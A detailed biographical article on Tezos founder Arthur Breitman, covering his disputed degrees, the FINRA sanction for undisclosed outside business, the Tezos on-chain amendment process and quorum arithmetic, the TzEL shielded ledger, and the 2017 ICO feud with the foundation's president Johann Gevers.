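# Arthur Breitman: from quantitative finance and Waymo to Tezos and AI risk

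## Education and work before Tezos

Arthur Breitman is a French-born computer scientist and entrepreneur who founded the blockchain Tezos with his wife, Kathleen Breitman. He began as a quantitative analyst, someone who builds mathematical models to price or trade financial assets, at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. He then worked on self-driving cars at Google X and Waymo. According to a profile by The Big Whale, a network for the digital-asset industry, he has sat on the council of the Tezos Foundation since February 2021 and is a director of Trilitech, a London team that works on Tezos. He has also put money into alignment research, and he posts about the risks of advanced AI.

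A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep by following common rules, with no central operator. The token, or unit of account, of the Tezos blockchain is the tez. Tezos uses proof of stake to choose who adds each new batch of entries, called a block. Participants who hold more tokens, or have received more by delegation from others, get to add blocks more often. A rule change that is incompatible with the old software is a hard fork, and if some users refuse it the blockchain can split in two. Tezos instead uses on-chain governance, in which participants change the rules by votes recorded on the blockchain.

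Tezos raised $232 million in 2017 through an initial coin offering (ICO), in which a new blockchain project raises funds from the public in exchange for tokens. The Tezos Foundation, in the Swiss town of Zug, received and controlled the money. Dynamic Ledger Solutions (DLS), the Delaware company that Breitman registered to develop Tezos, owned the technology. In AI, alignment is the problem of making systems pursue the aims their makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

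### Two schools, one disputed degree

Breitman's published biographies agree that he studied at the École Polytechnique, the French engineering school near Paris, and then at the Courant Institute, New York University's mathematics and computer science institute. They give no years for either, and they differ on what qualification he left Courant with.

The World Policy Conference's speaker biography, *Arthur Breitman*, says he holds a master's degree in financial mathematics. *Arthur Breitman* on the site of The Tie, a digital-asset data company, lists the same degree in nearly the same words, so the two count as one source. The Big Whale and IQ.wiki's *Arthur Breitman*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cryptocurrency, instead credit him with a doctorate in computer science. These two also seem related, since they share other details that the conference biographies lack. CoinDesk's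 2025 speaker biography, *Arthur Breitman*, says he studied applied mathematics at the two schools but leaves out the degrees.

The master's is much more likely than the doctorate. Conference organisers usually print what a speaker sends them, and someone with a doctorate in computer science has little reason to list a master's instead. According to press accounts of the early Tezos years, he also studied financial mathematics at NYU under Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*. That is the ordinary training for the job he took next. IQ.wiki is also wrong about a checkable fact of his career, discussed below. Proof would have to come from the university's degree records or a dissertation with his name on it.

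The Big Whale and IQ.wiki also report that at 18 he won a bronze medal for France at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a yearly programming contest for secondary-school students. IQ.wiki gives his birth year as 1985, which suggests he competed in 2003, or in 2004 if his birthday falls late in the year.

Breitman did not win the medal in 2003. A few days after that year's contest, Kelson (2003) reported in *De l'argent et du bronze pour la France aux IOI* that the French team had won two medals, its best result so far: a silver for Lucien Pech and a bronze for Benoît Roche. The previous year's official announcement, *Une médaille d'argent pour la France aux Olympiades Internationales d'Informatique* (2002), listed a single silver, for Benjamin Gaillard. So either the medal dates from 2004, or the age or the birth year is wrong, or there was no medal. The olympiad's statistics site,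 which Kalinicenko runs, is the place to check, and the entry could be under Meunier, a surname Breitman has also used. For now the claim rests on two profiles that may well share a source.

### The banks

Breitman apparently worked first at Goldman Sachs, as a quantitative analyst, and then at Morgan Stanley. The only evidence for this sequence is the order in which his biographies list the jobs, and they don't give the years he was at Goldman. The World Policy Conference says he was also a quantitative analyst at Morgan Stanley, while The Big Whale says he was a vice president there. Both can be true, because vice president is a mid-level grade that many employees of American investment banks hold.

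IQ.wiki instead says that Breitman left Goldman Sachs in 2014 to start DLS, which is wrong. In 2018 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms and their staff, settled with him over his conduct at Morgan Stanley between February 2014 and April 2016. His employment there ended on April 21, 2016. Irrera, Stecklow and McCrank, who covered the settlement for Reuters in April 2018, also reported that he worked at Morgan Stanley in 2014 and 2015 and left in 2016. The IQ.wiki entry is also inconsistent, because it places a Morgan Stanley job after the Goldman one.

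In an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) for *Fortune*'s *Future of Finance*, Breitman said that working in finance had given him some skill in financial engineering and an understanding of microeconomics. He meant elementary questions, such as what an asset is, how cash flows work and what an interest rate is, rather than how existing banks and exchanges work. He argued that designing a blockchain requires knowledge of cryptography, distributed systems, finance and economics, and that many designers lack the last two.

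His example was Terra, whose stablecoin, TerraUSD, was a token meant to hold a steady price of one dollar. Terra's software would swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, a sister token, rather than for dollars held in reserve. A departing holder would get an eightieth of a Luna if Luna was at $80, but a hundred Luna if it was at one cent. If many people left together, the new Luna would push down its price, so the next person out would need even more of it. Nothing outside this loop could stop the fall, and in May 2022 both tokens collapsed. Breitman thought the flaw was "pretty obvious" to anyone with a background in financial engineering, and found it bizarre that people from traditional finance had been fooled.

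Breitman traced the idea to an earlier project, Basis, which also planned to operate without a full reserve of dollars. When its coin slipped below a dollar, Basis would take coins off the market by selling bonds that paid out in future coins. Buyers would want the bonds only while they expected demand for the coin to recover and grow, so the bonds could fail to sell when the coin most needed support. Breitman said a venture fund had emailed him to ask for due diligence on the project. "I told them exactly why it would collapse, and they still invested anyway," he recalled. He blamed ignorance in part, but also said that some people want to turn a blind eye and that there was an unhealthy cynicism in the industry.

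The anecdote is plausible, but it is his own recollection, and he told it more than a year after Terra's collapse had made such warnings look wise. He named no fund and gave no date. His forecast about Basis was never tested, because its founders shut it down in December 2018, before launch, and blamed American securities regulation. The closest thing to a test of his argument was Terra, whose collapse supported it.

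### The FINRA sanction

FINRA's case against Breitman began with the allegation that he never told his employer, Morgan Stanley, about Tezos. Breitman was a registered securities professional, and FINRA's rules require such professionals to give their employer written notice before taking on outside business from which they have a "reasonable expectation of compensation", so that the firm can look for conflicts of interest. FINRA also criticized a financial forecast that Breitman had made.

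FINRA found that Breitman had hired advisers and a chief operations officer, launched a website, and sought up to $10 million in working capital. Crowdfund Insider's *FINRA Sanctions Arthur Breitman, Co-Founder of Tezos* reports from the findings that he had also invested about $80,000 of his own money. The technology was at first meant for certain over-the-counter securities transactions, which parties make directly rather than through an exchange, so it was close to his employer's business. He gave a business plan to twelve prospective investors, four of whom were Morgan Stanley customers. The plan listed him as chief executive with a proposed salary of $200,000 a year.

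FINRA also found that Breitman had falsely stated on Morgan Stanley's compliance questionnaires, in June 2014 and again in May 2015, that he had disclosed all his outside business. It held that promoting Tezos under a pseudonym, L. M. Goodman, had "effectively concealed" his part in it from the bank. He had used the same name on the two papers in which he first proposed Tezos in 2014.

FINRA also found that Breitman's plan broke its rule against exaggerated or unwarranted claims and forecasts in such documents. The plan projected that the company would be worth between $2 billion and $20 billion if it survived 15 years. Breitman had based the financial projections on Ripple and Ethereum, which were already established, while Tezos was still in development and had no revenue. FINRA judged that the plan left out the risks and gave investors no sound basis for evaluating the company.

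Breitman signed the settlement on April 17, 2018, without admitting or denying the findings, and FINRA accepted it the next day. He was fined $20,000 and suspended for two years from associating with any FINRA member firm. The suspension had little practical effect because he had left the industry two years earlier. His lawyer, Sarah Lightdale, said that he had cooperated fully and was pleased to put a "personal matter" behind him, and that the settlement had no bearing on the launch of the Tezos network.

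Kathleen Breitman had given Reuters a different account in June 2017, before the case. "We made all the proper disclosures," she said, adding that Tezos had been a hobby and that they had never intended to commercialise the software. Her account is hard to reconcile with a business plan that included a salary, and it conflicts with messages that Reuters reviewed. In an email of early 2015, Arthur Breitman told an acquaintance that he wanted to build a business on Tezos while avoiding any public association with it. In other messages, he worried that his activities might conflict with his job.

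There is strong evidence for the central claim, that Breitman ran an undisclosed venture while at the bank. A settlement without admission is weaker evidence than a judgment after a hearing, because no one was cross-examined, but Reuters had a copy of the business plan and had published its own investigation in October 2017, six months before the settlement.

The conduct in FINRA's findings ended in April 2016, more than a year before the public sent any money to the 2017 ICO, so the sanction does not cover the fundraise. Crowdfund Insider opened its story by tying the sanction to Breitman's dealings with the ICO, which could easily lead readers to think FINRA had ruled on it.

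### Google X and Waymo

The only information on Breitman's next job comes from his biographies. The World Policy Conference says he worked at "X and Waymo on self-driving cars" before he turned to Tezos full time. CoinDesk and The Big Whale describe him as a research engineer at Google and Waymo, while IQ.wiki names Google X. These names probably refer to the same period of work. X, formerly Google X, is the laboratory where Google's parent company, Alphabet, develops its long-shot projects. The self-driving car was one of them until December 2016, when Alphabet made it a separate company called Waymo.

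The biographies give no dates for the Waymo job. The project took the name Waymo in December 2016, eight months after Breitman left Morgan Stanley. If the names in the biographies are exact, he joined X after April 2016 and was still on the project when it became Waymo. If he was working on Tezos full time by the July 2017 fundraise, he spent several months at most at Waymo itself. The biographies may instead use the newer name for work he finished earlier. Either way, a short stay is consistent with his telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that he had spent many years in quantitative finance and "a bit in robotics".

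The Big Whale says Breitman became chief technology officer of DLS in April 2016, the month he left the bank. Taken literally, this means he held that post and the Google job at the same time. The World Policy Conference says he did the car work before he was involved in Tezos *full time*, which is consistent with such an overlap.

The biographies say only that Breitman was a "research engineer" at Waymo and worked on "self-driving cars". Self-driving cars depend on machine learning, above all to recognise what their cameras and other sensors pick up, but engineers on such projects also build maps, simulators, route planners and a lot of ordinary software. The biographies don't specify which of these he worked on, so his job at Waymo is not evidence that he has trained or studied machine-learning systems.

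## How Tezos changes its own rules, and why

Breitman set out the design of Tezos in two papers in 2014, both signed "L. M. Goodman". The position paper, dated August 3, makes the case for the project. The white paper, *Tezos – a self-amending crypto-ledger*, followed on September 2 and gives the technical design. The pseudonym helped to hide the project from Morgan Stanley, but the name was probably a joking reference to the journalist Leah McGrath Goodman. In March 2014 she had claimed in *Newsweek* that a Californian engineer was Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, which the engineer denied.

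Both papers address a question Bitcoin had left open, which is who decides on changes to a blockchain's rules. The rules are software that many people run on their own machines. Nobody can make them install a new version, so any hard fork risks a split.

The position paper treats such a split as a coordination game. A currency has value because people expect others to accept it, so each user wants to hold whichever branch others will value. Everyone looks for an obvious default, known as a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling. The default may be the branch that the best-known developers recommend or that a government demands, even if the other branch is better. Breitman concluded that whoever can move the default controls the currency. That makes a core development team a weak point even if its members mean well, because an attacker can pressure them.

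### Three answers

Bitcoin's users mostly change its rules as little as possible, and the best argument for this starts from Breitman's own premise. If a currency is only as sound as the expectations around it, a routine way to change its rules is also a routine way to attack it. Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins is credible because hardly anyone would consider a proposal to raise it, and there is no committee to bribe or vote to win. Breitman dismissed the cap in a footnote, arguing that "Bitcoin is what the consensus says it is". He is right, but the users' habit of refusing changes is part of that consensus and is hard to shift.

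The drawback is that improvements appear in rival currencies instead. Breitman compared this to a market in which new phones could not call old ones. A better currency either fails to attract users or succeeds at the expense of people whose savings are in the old one.

Ethereum, the blockchain that Vitalik Buterin co-founded, changes often, through hard forks that developers, businesses and users agree on in public discussion. People's software changes only when they install the new version, so any group can refuse and carry on without the rest. In 2016 a thief drained the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. As *The Governance of Blockchains* recounts, Buterin championed a fork to reverse the theft and most of the community followed him, while a minority kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, with their coins and the old rules intact.

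Ethereum has also changed its rules. In 2022 it replaced its method of choosing who adds blocks, without a binding vote. In September 2026 Buterin said that an upgrade planned for 2027 would probably be the last "normal" fork before a deeper rebuild, according to The Block's *'It's really not just a blockchain anymore'* (2026).

Breitman wanted a vote of token holders to be the default way to change Tezos's rules. The position paper describes a popular developer who announces a fork of Tezos without putting it to the vote. Holders would ask why he had skipped the vote, and the likely answer is that he would have lost. Each holder would then expect the others to reject the fork, however famous the developer. The network could still adopt good ideas from elsewhere. During the DAO crisis, Breitman argued for explicit votes in *Tezos*, an episode of the podcast Epicenter. After the first voted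 upgrade, he told CoinDesk (2019) that upgrades could be "automated, decentralized, and self-funding", the last meaning that a proposal can include a payment to its authors.

### The amendment procedure

For Tezos to replace its own rules, part of the software has to stay fixed. That part is the shell, which passes messages between computers and stores the ledger. The protocol, which defines which transactions and blocks are valid, plugs into the shell. In the position paper, the protocol needs only two functions. The first, *apply*, takes the current ledger state and a new block, and returns either a new state or an error. The second, *score*, rates a state so that the shell can choose between competing branches.

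On most blockchains, applying a block changes only balances and other data. On Tezos it can also change the protocol, so one block can set the rules used to validate the next. Breitman credited the idea to Nomic, a game by the philosopher Peter Suber in which players change the rules as they play. The voting rules are part of the protocol, so a vote can change them too.

Tezos' *The Amendment (and Voting) Process* describes five periods of about 14 days each, or roughly two and a half months in all. Only participants who add blocks, which Tezos calls bakers, can vote. A baker's voting weight is the tez it owns plus the tez others have delegated to it, measured when the period begins.

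In the proposal period, a baker submits the hash of a new protocol's source code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. Each baker can back up to 20 proposals. The proposal with the most voting weight goes forward, unless there is a tie or too few bakers took part. In the exploration period, bakers vote Yea, Nay or Pass on it. A cooldown period without voting then gives people time to read and test the code. Bakers vote again in the promotion period, under the same rules. If the proposal passes, the adoption period gives everyone two weeks to update their tools. The new protocol applies from the first block after that period.

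The white paper described a stricter test phase, in which the network itself would run the candidate on a test chain before the second vote. The Florence upgrade removed the test chain in 2021, according to Tezos' *History of amendments*. Developers now set up test networks themselves, so testing depends on their diligence. The voting documentation also warns that if bakers approve a hash whose code does not compile, activation fails on every computer and the chain gets stuck.

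Each of the two votes has to clear two bars. Turnout, which includes Pass votes, must reach a quorum, and Yea must exceed 80 percent of Yea and Nay combined. The quorum depends on a running average of past turnout:

quorum = 20% + 0.5 × average turnout

new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × latest turnout

The quorum therefore always lies between 20 and 70 percent. The white paper's version started at 80 percent and had no such ceiling.

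Suppose bakers control 100 million tez of voting power and average turnout stands at 60 percent. The quorum is 20 + 30 = 50 percent. Bakers cast 36 million Yea, 8 million Nay and 8 million Pass, and the proposal passes. Small changes in behaviour would have sunk it:

| What happens | Yea / Nay / Pass (millions) | Turnout | Yea share of Yea + Nay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes as cast | 36 / 8 / 8 | 52% | 81.8% | Passes |
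| Pass voters stay away | 36 / 8 / 0 | 44% | 81.8% | Fails quorum |
| Pass voters choose Nay | 36 / 16 / 0 | 52% | 69.2% | Fails supermajority |
| Nay voters stay away | 36 / 0 / 8 | 44% | 100% | Fails quorum |

A Pass vote thus helps a proposal that is short of turnout. In the last row, the opponents would have won by not voting, because their Nay votes supplied the quorum. After the vote as cast, average turnout falls to 58.4 percent and the next quorum to 49.2 percent. Because the quorum falls with turnout, repeated low turnout doesn't block the procedure.

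### Stake, OCaml and Michelson

Under proof of stake, the people who vote also make the blocks. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which miners compete to add blocks by using computing power and need not own any bitcoin. Breitman objected that a majority of miners could block a fork until users agreed to pay them more. He also objected to the cost, which he put at about $2.16 million a day in June 2014.

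Staking has its own weakness, because signing a block takes so little computation that a baker could sign two competing branches and collect the reward on whichever one won. The white paper addresses this by requiring a security deposit, which a baker forfeits by signing both.

The white paper also describes how the network picks bakers at random, using a seed that combines numbers chosen by earlier bakers. It estimates how much an attacker could bias the selection by trying many seeds on a secret branch. An attacker with 10 percent of the stake would normally get about 205 of the 2,048 blocks in a cycle, and could expect about 300 after more than a trillion tries. Each further gain takes vastly more computation, and the design deliberately makes each try slow.

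Running a baker takes equipment, attention and a minimum stake, now 6,000 tez, so Tezos lets holders delegate. In the white paper, one key spends an account's money and another, which may belong to someone else, signs blocks on its behalf. Holders can therefore delegate without giving up their coins. The baker also votes on their behalf, which ECADInfra (2025), a baking company, calls "a key part of our service". Since January 2025, delegated tez have counted for only a third of their value in allotting blocks, but they still count in full in votes, so a baker with little tez of its own can carry more weight in a vote than in making blocks.

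Breitman chose OCaml, a programming language from the French research institute INRIA, because voters need to know exactly what a piece of code will do. Before a program runs, OCaml checks that the program never mixes up different kinds of data. This rules out many of the memory errors common in C++, the language of Bitcoin's software. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can generate OCaml code from a proof that the code is correct. Breitman suggested that the protocol might one day accept only amendments that come with a proof that they respect certain properties, which would serve as a sort of constitution. The current voting rules don't require such a proof.

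He oversold formal verification in places. In the position paper, he lists famous software disasters, including the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of nearly half a billion dollars, and says that formal verification could have prevented them all. Knight's staff had left obsolete code on one of its servers, which a proof about the new code would not have caught.

The French company OCamlPro, which specialises in the language, turned the papers into software. Breitman hired it, and it developed the Tezos prototype between March 2014 and July 2017, according to TZ APAC's *What is Tezos?*

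Michelson extends the same approach to smart contracts, the programs that users put on the blockchain. Its instructions take values from the top of a stack and put results back. Before a contract runs, the system checks that every instruction will get the type of value it needs. This small, strict language is easier to reason about than a general-purpose one. In 2021, Nomadic Labs, a Paris company that develops Tezos, released version 1.0 of Mi-Cho-Coq, a tool for proving Michelson contracts correct in Coq.

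Such proofs show only that a program meets a written specification, and the people who write the specification can leave something out. In October 2020, the company published its formal verification of Dexter, an exchange that ran as a set of contracts. Four months later, it announced a flaw in the exchange, before any funds were lost.

### Twenty-one upgrades

The network went live in 2018, later than planned, and its first voted upgrade, Athens, took effect in May 2019. Breitman counted 14 upgrades by August 2023, which agrees with the official history. There had been 21 by late November 2026. The latest, Ushuaia, took effect on June 30 that year "with no fork or disruption", according to Tezos' *15x Bandwidth, Better Rollup Governance* (2026). Voted upgrades have replaced the method of agreeing on blocks, cut the minimum time between blocks to 10 seconds and then 8, and changed the voting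 procedure itself.

Bakers have turned down few proposals. Brest A, in June 2019, received 0.35 percent of the votes in its proposal period, advanced because it had no rival, and then failed with 0.26 percent in favour. It requested 6,000 tez, far above the usual fee. The Babylon upgrade then introduced a 5 percent threshold for leaving the proposal period, and the first version of Carthage missed it with 3.5 percent. A revised Carthage passed. Oxford also needed a second version, which arrived in December 2023, four months after the first. Nomadic Labs had presented a plan to tie the creation of new tez to the share staked alongside the first Oxford, but it took effect only with the Paris upgrade in June 2024, and bakers' resistance is a likely reason for the delay.

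Breitman called turnout on Athens "a huge success", with over 80 percent voting in each of two rounds. Two years later, Granada narrowly met its quorum. Nobody voted against it, but turnout was 54.1 percent against a quorum of 53.4, according to Stockhead's *Tezos' Granada upgrade passes* (2021). Nomadic Labs' *Tezos' Ushuaia Upgrade Goes Live* (2026) reports "broad participation" for Ushuaia but gives no figure.

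Tezos still relies on some off-chain coordination. In March 2023 Nomadic Labs found a flaw in the Mumbai upgrade that could have stalled the chain, and it released a patched version. In its incident report, Nomadic Labs calls the fix a "user-activated protocol override", which means that operators install software that replaces the protocol bakers voted on with the patched one. This is sensible engineering, but it requires users to trust a development team, which the vote was supposed to make unnecessary.

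### Do large holders rule?

Votes weighted by coins give the largest holders the most power. Buterin's *Notes on Blockchain Governance*, an essay of December 2017 that HackerNoon republished in 2019, calls binding on-chain votes overrated and informal governance "much less bad than commonly thought". Turnout in coin votes tends to be low, he argued, so a few rich holders can decide the result. Small holders are also cheap to bribe, because each knows that a single vote will almost never change the outcome, so even a tiny payment is worth more to them than voting well.

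In *Against on-chain governance* (2017), Vlad Zamfir, another Ethereum researcher, objected to the automatic switch. When the people who run a network's computers have to install each upgrade themselves, a change needs their cooperation, whereas on Tezos it takes effect unless they act to stop it.

The main reply, given in Breitman's papers, is that those who hold the most also lose the most if a bad rule ruins the currency. This argument works for people voting with their own money, but it is weaker for bakers voting with delegated tez and weaker still for exchanges voting with their customers' coins. The 80 percent rule does more to protect minorities. If turnout only just meets a 50 percent quorum and nobody votes "pass", large holders need a little over 40 percent of all voting power to push a change through but only 10 percent to block one.

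Another reply is that informal systems have powerful insiders too, which Buterin largely accepted. Finance Magnates reported that he had little enthusiasm for rule by core developers and preferred to weigh several signals, including coin votes. Tezos users who dislike an upgrade can also refuse it and start a rival chain, as Ethereum Classic's supporters did. But Breitman's Schelling-point argument implies that such a chain would be nearly worthless, so leaving is a weaker option for dissenters on Tezos than on Ethereum.

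The record supports Breitman in that delegation has kept turnout well above the level Buterin worried about, at least in the votes with published figures, and the upgrades have not split the network. It also supports his critics, because a handful of teams write the proposals. Nomadic Labs, Trilitech and Functori developed Ushuaia, and Breitman is a director of Trilitech. Bakers can send a proposal back, as they did with Carthage, but they seldom do, and the developers still set the agenda.

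### TzEL and the quantum threat

Breitman's recent technical work deals with quantum computers, which could one day break the elliptic-curve cryptography that most blockchains use. Private payments are already exposed, because anyone can copy the encrypted records now and decrypt them once such computers exist. TzEL, short for Tezos Encrypted Ledger, is a payment system meant to withstand these attacks. Nomadic Labs' *Introducing TzEL* (2026) announced its launch on a test network on May 14, 2026. "With TzEL, we set out to build a shielded ledger for Tezos," Breitman said in the announcement. His "we" suggests that he helped design it, though the white paper, *TzEL*, is signed only "TzEL contributors".

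TzEL keeps money in private notes. The public ledger shows only a fingerprint of each note and an encrypted message to its recipient. To spend a note, a wallet publishes a one-use serial number derived from the note and the owner's secret, and the system rejects any number that has already been used. A mathematical proof shows that the spender owned the note and that the sums balance, without revealing the amounts. Zcash, an older private currency, works similarly. TzEL's designers replaced the elliptic curves with hash functions wherever they could. They used ML-KEM, a US government standard, to encrypt messages to recipients, and STARKs, which also rely on hash functions, for the proofs.

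The proofs are large, about 300 kilobytes each, so TzEL sends them through a separate data network that Tezos added in 2024. They are also slow to compute, and a wallet can have an outside server compute them. The wallet first signs the exact transaction, so the server cannot redirect the money, but it can learn when notes at that address are spent. Anyone can still see the time and type of each transaction and how many notes it used.

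TzEL runs as a rollup, a system that processes transactions outside the main chain and reports the results to it. Anyone can deploy a rollup on Tezos, so TzEL did not need a vote, but protecting the main chain requires one. Ushuaia introduced quantum-resistant accounts on test networks only. Tezos' *Why post-quantum, why now?* (September 2026) announced a preview network for a fully post-quantum version of the blockchain, including new ways for bakers to sign blocks and for the data network to check its contents. The developers plan to submit the changes to bakers as a series of amendments.

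## The 2017 fundraise and the fight over it

The Tezos Foundation received the money that people gave in 2017 to build Tezos, while Breitman's company, DLS, kept the software. Token holders vote on the rules of Tezos but have no vote over that money. By October 2017 the founders and the foundation's president were accusing each other in public, and contributors still had no tez. The main lawsuit over the fundraise did not end until August 2020.

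### Early backers and the plan for DLS

Breitman first sought $5 million to $10 million from banks, but none agreed. By 2016, ten backers had put in $612,000. Kathleen Breitman told an online forum for traders that wealthy people and hedge funds had bought a small number of tokens at a discount. She was probably referring to the same backers. Tim Draper, a venture capitalist, became a backer in May 2017.

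Sources usually give Draper's investment as $1.5 million, but he says that figure combines two deals. His firm paid $500,000 for a tenth of DLS in May, and in July it joined a $1 million pool that took part in the public sale. Judge Richard Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted this in his 2018 ruling in the contributors' lawsuit, *In re Tezos Securities Litigation*. He added that the plaintiff who had alleged the larger figure seemed to concede the point. Draper's account is therefore the better one, and it implies that DLS was worth about $5 million that spring.

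Seeborg's order also describes the whole plan, though he took most of the facts from the plaintiff's complaint, as judges must at that stage. The Breitmans had formed DLS in 2015, and in April 2017 they set up the foundation with the Zug law firm MME and Johann Gevers, a South African entrepreneur whom Breitman had met in 2011. The foundation would collect the public's money, buy DLS and take over development. In return, DLS's shareholders would get 8.5 percent of the money raised and 10 percent of all the tokens created.

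The payment had conditions. Tezos first had to run as a blockchain for at least three months, according to finews.asia's *Record ICO Raises Eyebrows*, published in August 2017. CoinGeek reported that the shareholders' tokens would sit in a smart contract that released them monthly over 48 months. The cash part comes to:

8.5% × $232 million ≈ $19.7 million

The tokens were probably worth more than the cash. If DLS's shareholders took 10 percent of them, contributors got at most 90 percent for their $232 million. At the average price contributors paid, the shareholders' tokens were therefore worth at least a ninth of that sum, or about $26 million. The Breitmans would not have received all of it, because Draper owned a tenth of the company. If the 8.5 percent was a share of the coins raised rather than of their July value, it grew with the price of bitcoin to nearly $70 million by early December.

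Speaking to finews.asia, Thomas Linder, a tax partner at MME, defended the payout as a reward for years of development. He said the founders had chosen Switzerland partly for its liberal attitude to cryptocurrency and partly because a Swiss foundation is almost impossible to alter. That rigidity was meant to reassure contributors, but it also left the founders with no simple way to replace the foundation's president when they fell out with him.

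### Thirteen days in July

The sale opened on July 1, 2017 and ran for 2,000 Bitcoin blocks, about two weeks at the usual ten minutes a block. It raised 65,627 bitcoin, then worth about $156 million, and 361,122 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $76 million, according to CoinDesk's *$232 Million* (2017). No ICO had raised more. The number of tokens was not capped, so contributors could not know during the sale what share they would end up with. Roughly 30,000 people contributed, an average of about $7,700 each.

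On paper, the contributors made a non-refundable donation to the foundation rather than a purchase. The foundation promised only to "recommend" that users of the future network award each donor a matching number of tez, because a blockchain with no operator starts from whatever opening ledger its users agree to run. The foundation could publish a list of balances but could not force anyone to accept it. Donors, however, could not take back their bitcoin or ether once the transfer was recorded on the blockchain.

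The wording also had a legal use. American law requires anyone who sells securities to the public to register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption, and a gift to a non-profit is not an investment. Kathleen Breitman told Reuters that taking part was like giving to a public television station and getting a "tote bag" in return. Silver Miller, a law firm that represents investors, criticizes the remark on its page *Tezos Initial Coin Offering*. The foundation's contribution terms treated the whole procedure as taking place on Alderney, a small island in the English Channel where the software supposedly ran, and required disputes to be heard in the courts of Zug under Swiss law.

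It is unclear how many contributors knew this. According to the complaint, the foundation neither posted the terms on its English-language websites nor linked to them. The closest thing to a notice was one sentence, on page 10 of a 20-page document, referring readers to a legal text that the foundation would issue later.

There was also little outside supervision. The foundation claimed that the Swiss authority for foundations would supervise the fundraiser, but the authority told finews.asia that it was still evaluating the matter and had asked the foundation to contact Finma, the financial regulator. Linder replied that MME had a written assurance of approval, which he declined to show. Weak safeguards were common among large ICOs. In *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (2019), Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues compared the promises and the code of the 50 ICOs that raised the most in 2017, and found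 that many issuers had not even promised to protect buyers from self-dealing by insiders. Tezos at least had a foundation, rather than its founders, holding the money.

### What each side said

The Breitmans went public on October 18, 2017 with a statement called "The Path Forward", the same day that Reuters published its investigation of the feud. They argued that Gevers was failing at his job. *Is Tezos in Trouble?* (Roberts, 2017) quotes a statement to *Fortune* in which Kathleen Breitman wrote that he had missed deadlines, avoided council meetings, failed to hire staff and left people unpaid. She also accused him of pressing the other council members for a contract with a $1.5 million bonus that he had presented as worth $300,000. Arthur Breitman called this "an attempt at self-dealing" in a post on Medium. Their lawyer had asked the council to remove Gevers and, according to SiliconANGLE's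 report on the Reuters investigation, to give the couple a place on it.

Gevers thought that last request revealed the Breitmans' real aim. In an email that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained, he wrote that they had tried to "bypass the Swiss legal structure" and take over the foundation, and that their interference had delayed the project by months. He had told a meeting on September 21 that their involvement in his work was incompatible with the foundation's independence. He told Reuters that their campaign was an "illegal coup" based on "outright lies", according to Swissinfo's *Tezos Foundation rift sends out seismic ripples*.

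By December, contributors had filed three class actions that alleged fraud and breaches of federal securities law and demanded refunds, according to *Tezos founders push for legal bailout from Swiss foundation* (2017), a Reuters story reprinted by the New York law firm Anderson Kill. One of the suits also complained that nobody had told contributors the purchase of DLS could take more than three years. Arman Anvari of Illinois, who became lead plaintiff in the federal case in California, had given 250 ether, worth about $53,000 at the time. By December, the coins that contributors gave had more than quadrupled in value, and the contributors had still received nothing in return.

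### Who controlled the money

The foundation's assets grew from more than $400 million in October 2017 to $820 million in early December, and passed $1 billion before the end of the year as bitcoin's price rose sharply. A council of three had legal control: Gevers, the computer scientist Diego Olivier Fernandez Pons and the businessman Guido Schmitz-Krummacher. Bitcoin Suisse, a Swiss cryptocurrency broker, had agreed to co-sign every transfer of the coins, so Gevers could not have taken them on his own.

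The Breitmans controlled almost everything else. DLS owned the code, and an original council member complained that the couple also ran the foundation's domains, websites and email servers, which left it with no confidentiality in its communications. During the sale, Breitman himself apologised online for technical faults and promised to clean up the mess. Based on the facts the plaintiff alleged, Seeborg later described DLS and the foundation as "deeply intertwined, if not functionally interchangeable" during the ICO.

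That description fits July better than October. If the Breitmans had controlled the foundation after the sale, they would not have needed four months to remove its president. Nor would they have had to ask it to pay their legal bills, a request it had not granted by December. Who could dismiss Gevers was also in dispute. The couple obtained a legal opinion that anyone may seek the removal of a foundation director for mismanagement, but Fortune (2017) predicted that the fight would take months and might end in litigation. Most likely, the Breitmans ran the sale and then lost control of the proceeds.

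Pressure from contributors broke the deadlock. Ryan Jesperson, a former financial-technology executive from Utah who had taken part in the sale, organised a petition against Gevers. In February 2018 he set up a rival body, the T2 Foundation, to launch the network without him. This was a serious threat because the original foundation could only recommend an opening ledger and could not stop users from running a different one. On February 18 Kathleen Breitman told an audience at the University of California, Los Angeles, that the company planned on "going rogue".

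Four days later Gevers and Fernandez Pons resigned. Schmitz-Krummacher had already left in December. Jesperson became president, and Michel Mauny, another member of T2's board, joined him on the council. The Breitmans' side had won the fight for control of the foundation. The foundation said that Gevers had stepped down voluntarily, but Wieczner (2018) described it as an ousting in the title of her article, *Tezos Finally Plans to Launch ICO Coin After Ousting Swiss Foundation Head*. Gevers had written in January that he meant to step back once things were on track, which partly supports the foundation's account, but Jesperson had campaigned to remove him.

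### The bonus

The accusation against Gevers over his bonus never reached a court, and he reportedly left with $400,000. Organisations often pay to end a dispute, so the payment does not clear him, but it makes the claim that he had tried to embezzle less plausible.

The two figures for the bonus, $1.5 million and $300,000, may both have been honest. The bonus was in tokens that did not exist yet, so its value depended on the price used. Kathleen Breitman used what she called the "then-current valuation", which can only have come from the futures market, where people traded claims on tez before the launch. The futures reportedly fell by 75 percent once the quarrel became public, which alone would have cut $1.5 million to $375,000. Gevers may have worked from the lower price that contributors had paid. This is a guess, and even if it is right, he should have told the council about the market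 price. The contract and the minutes of the meeting would settle the matter.

### Who caused the delay

Before the sale, the team said the network would be running by mid-November 2017. A first public version appeared on June 30, 2018, and the full launch followed in September, about ten months late.

The founders blamed Gevers for not hiring or paying people. The foundation was indeed unable to pay creditors or developers for two months, until December 2017, because it had lost access to its bank accounts, according to Fintech News Switzerland's *Tezos Foundation President To "Step Back"*. It is unclear how much of that was Gevers's fault, since Swiss banks were generally wary of cryptocurrency clients in 2017.

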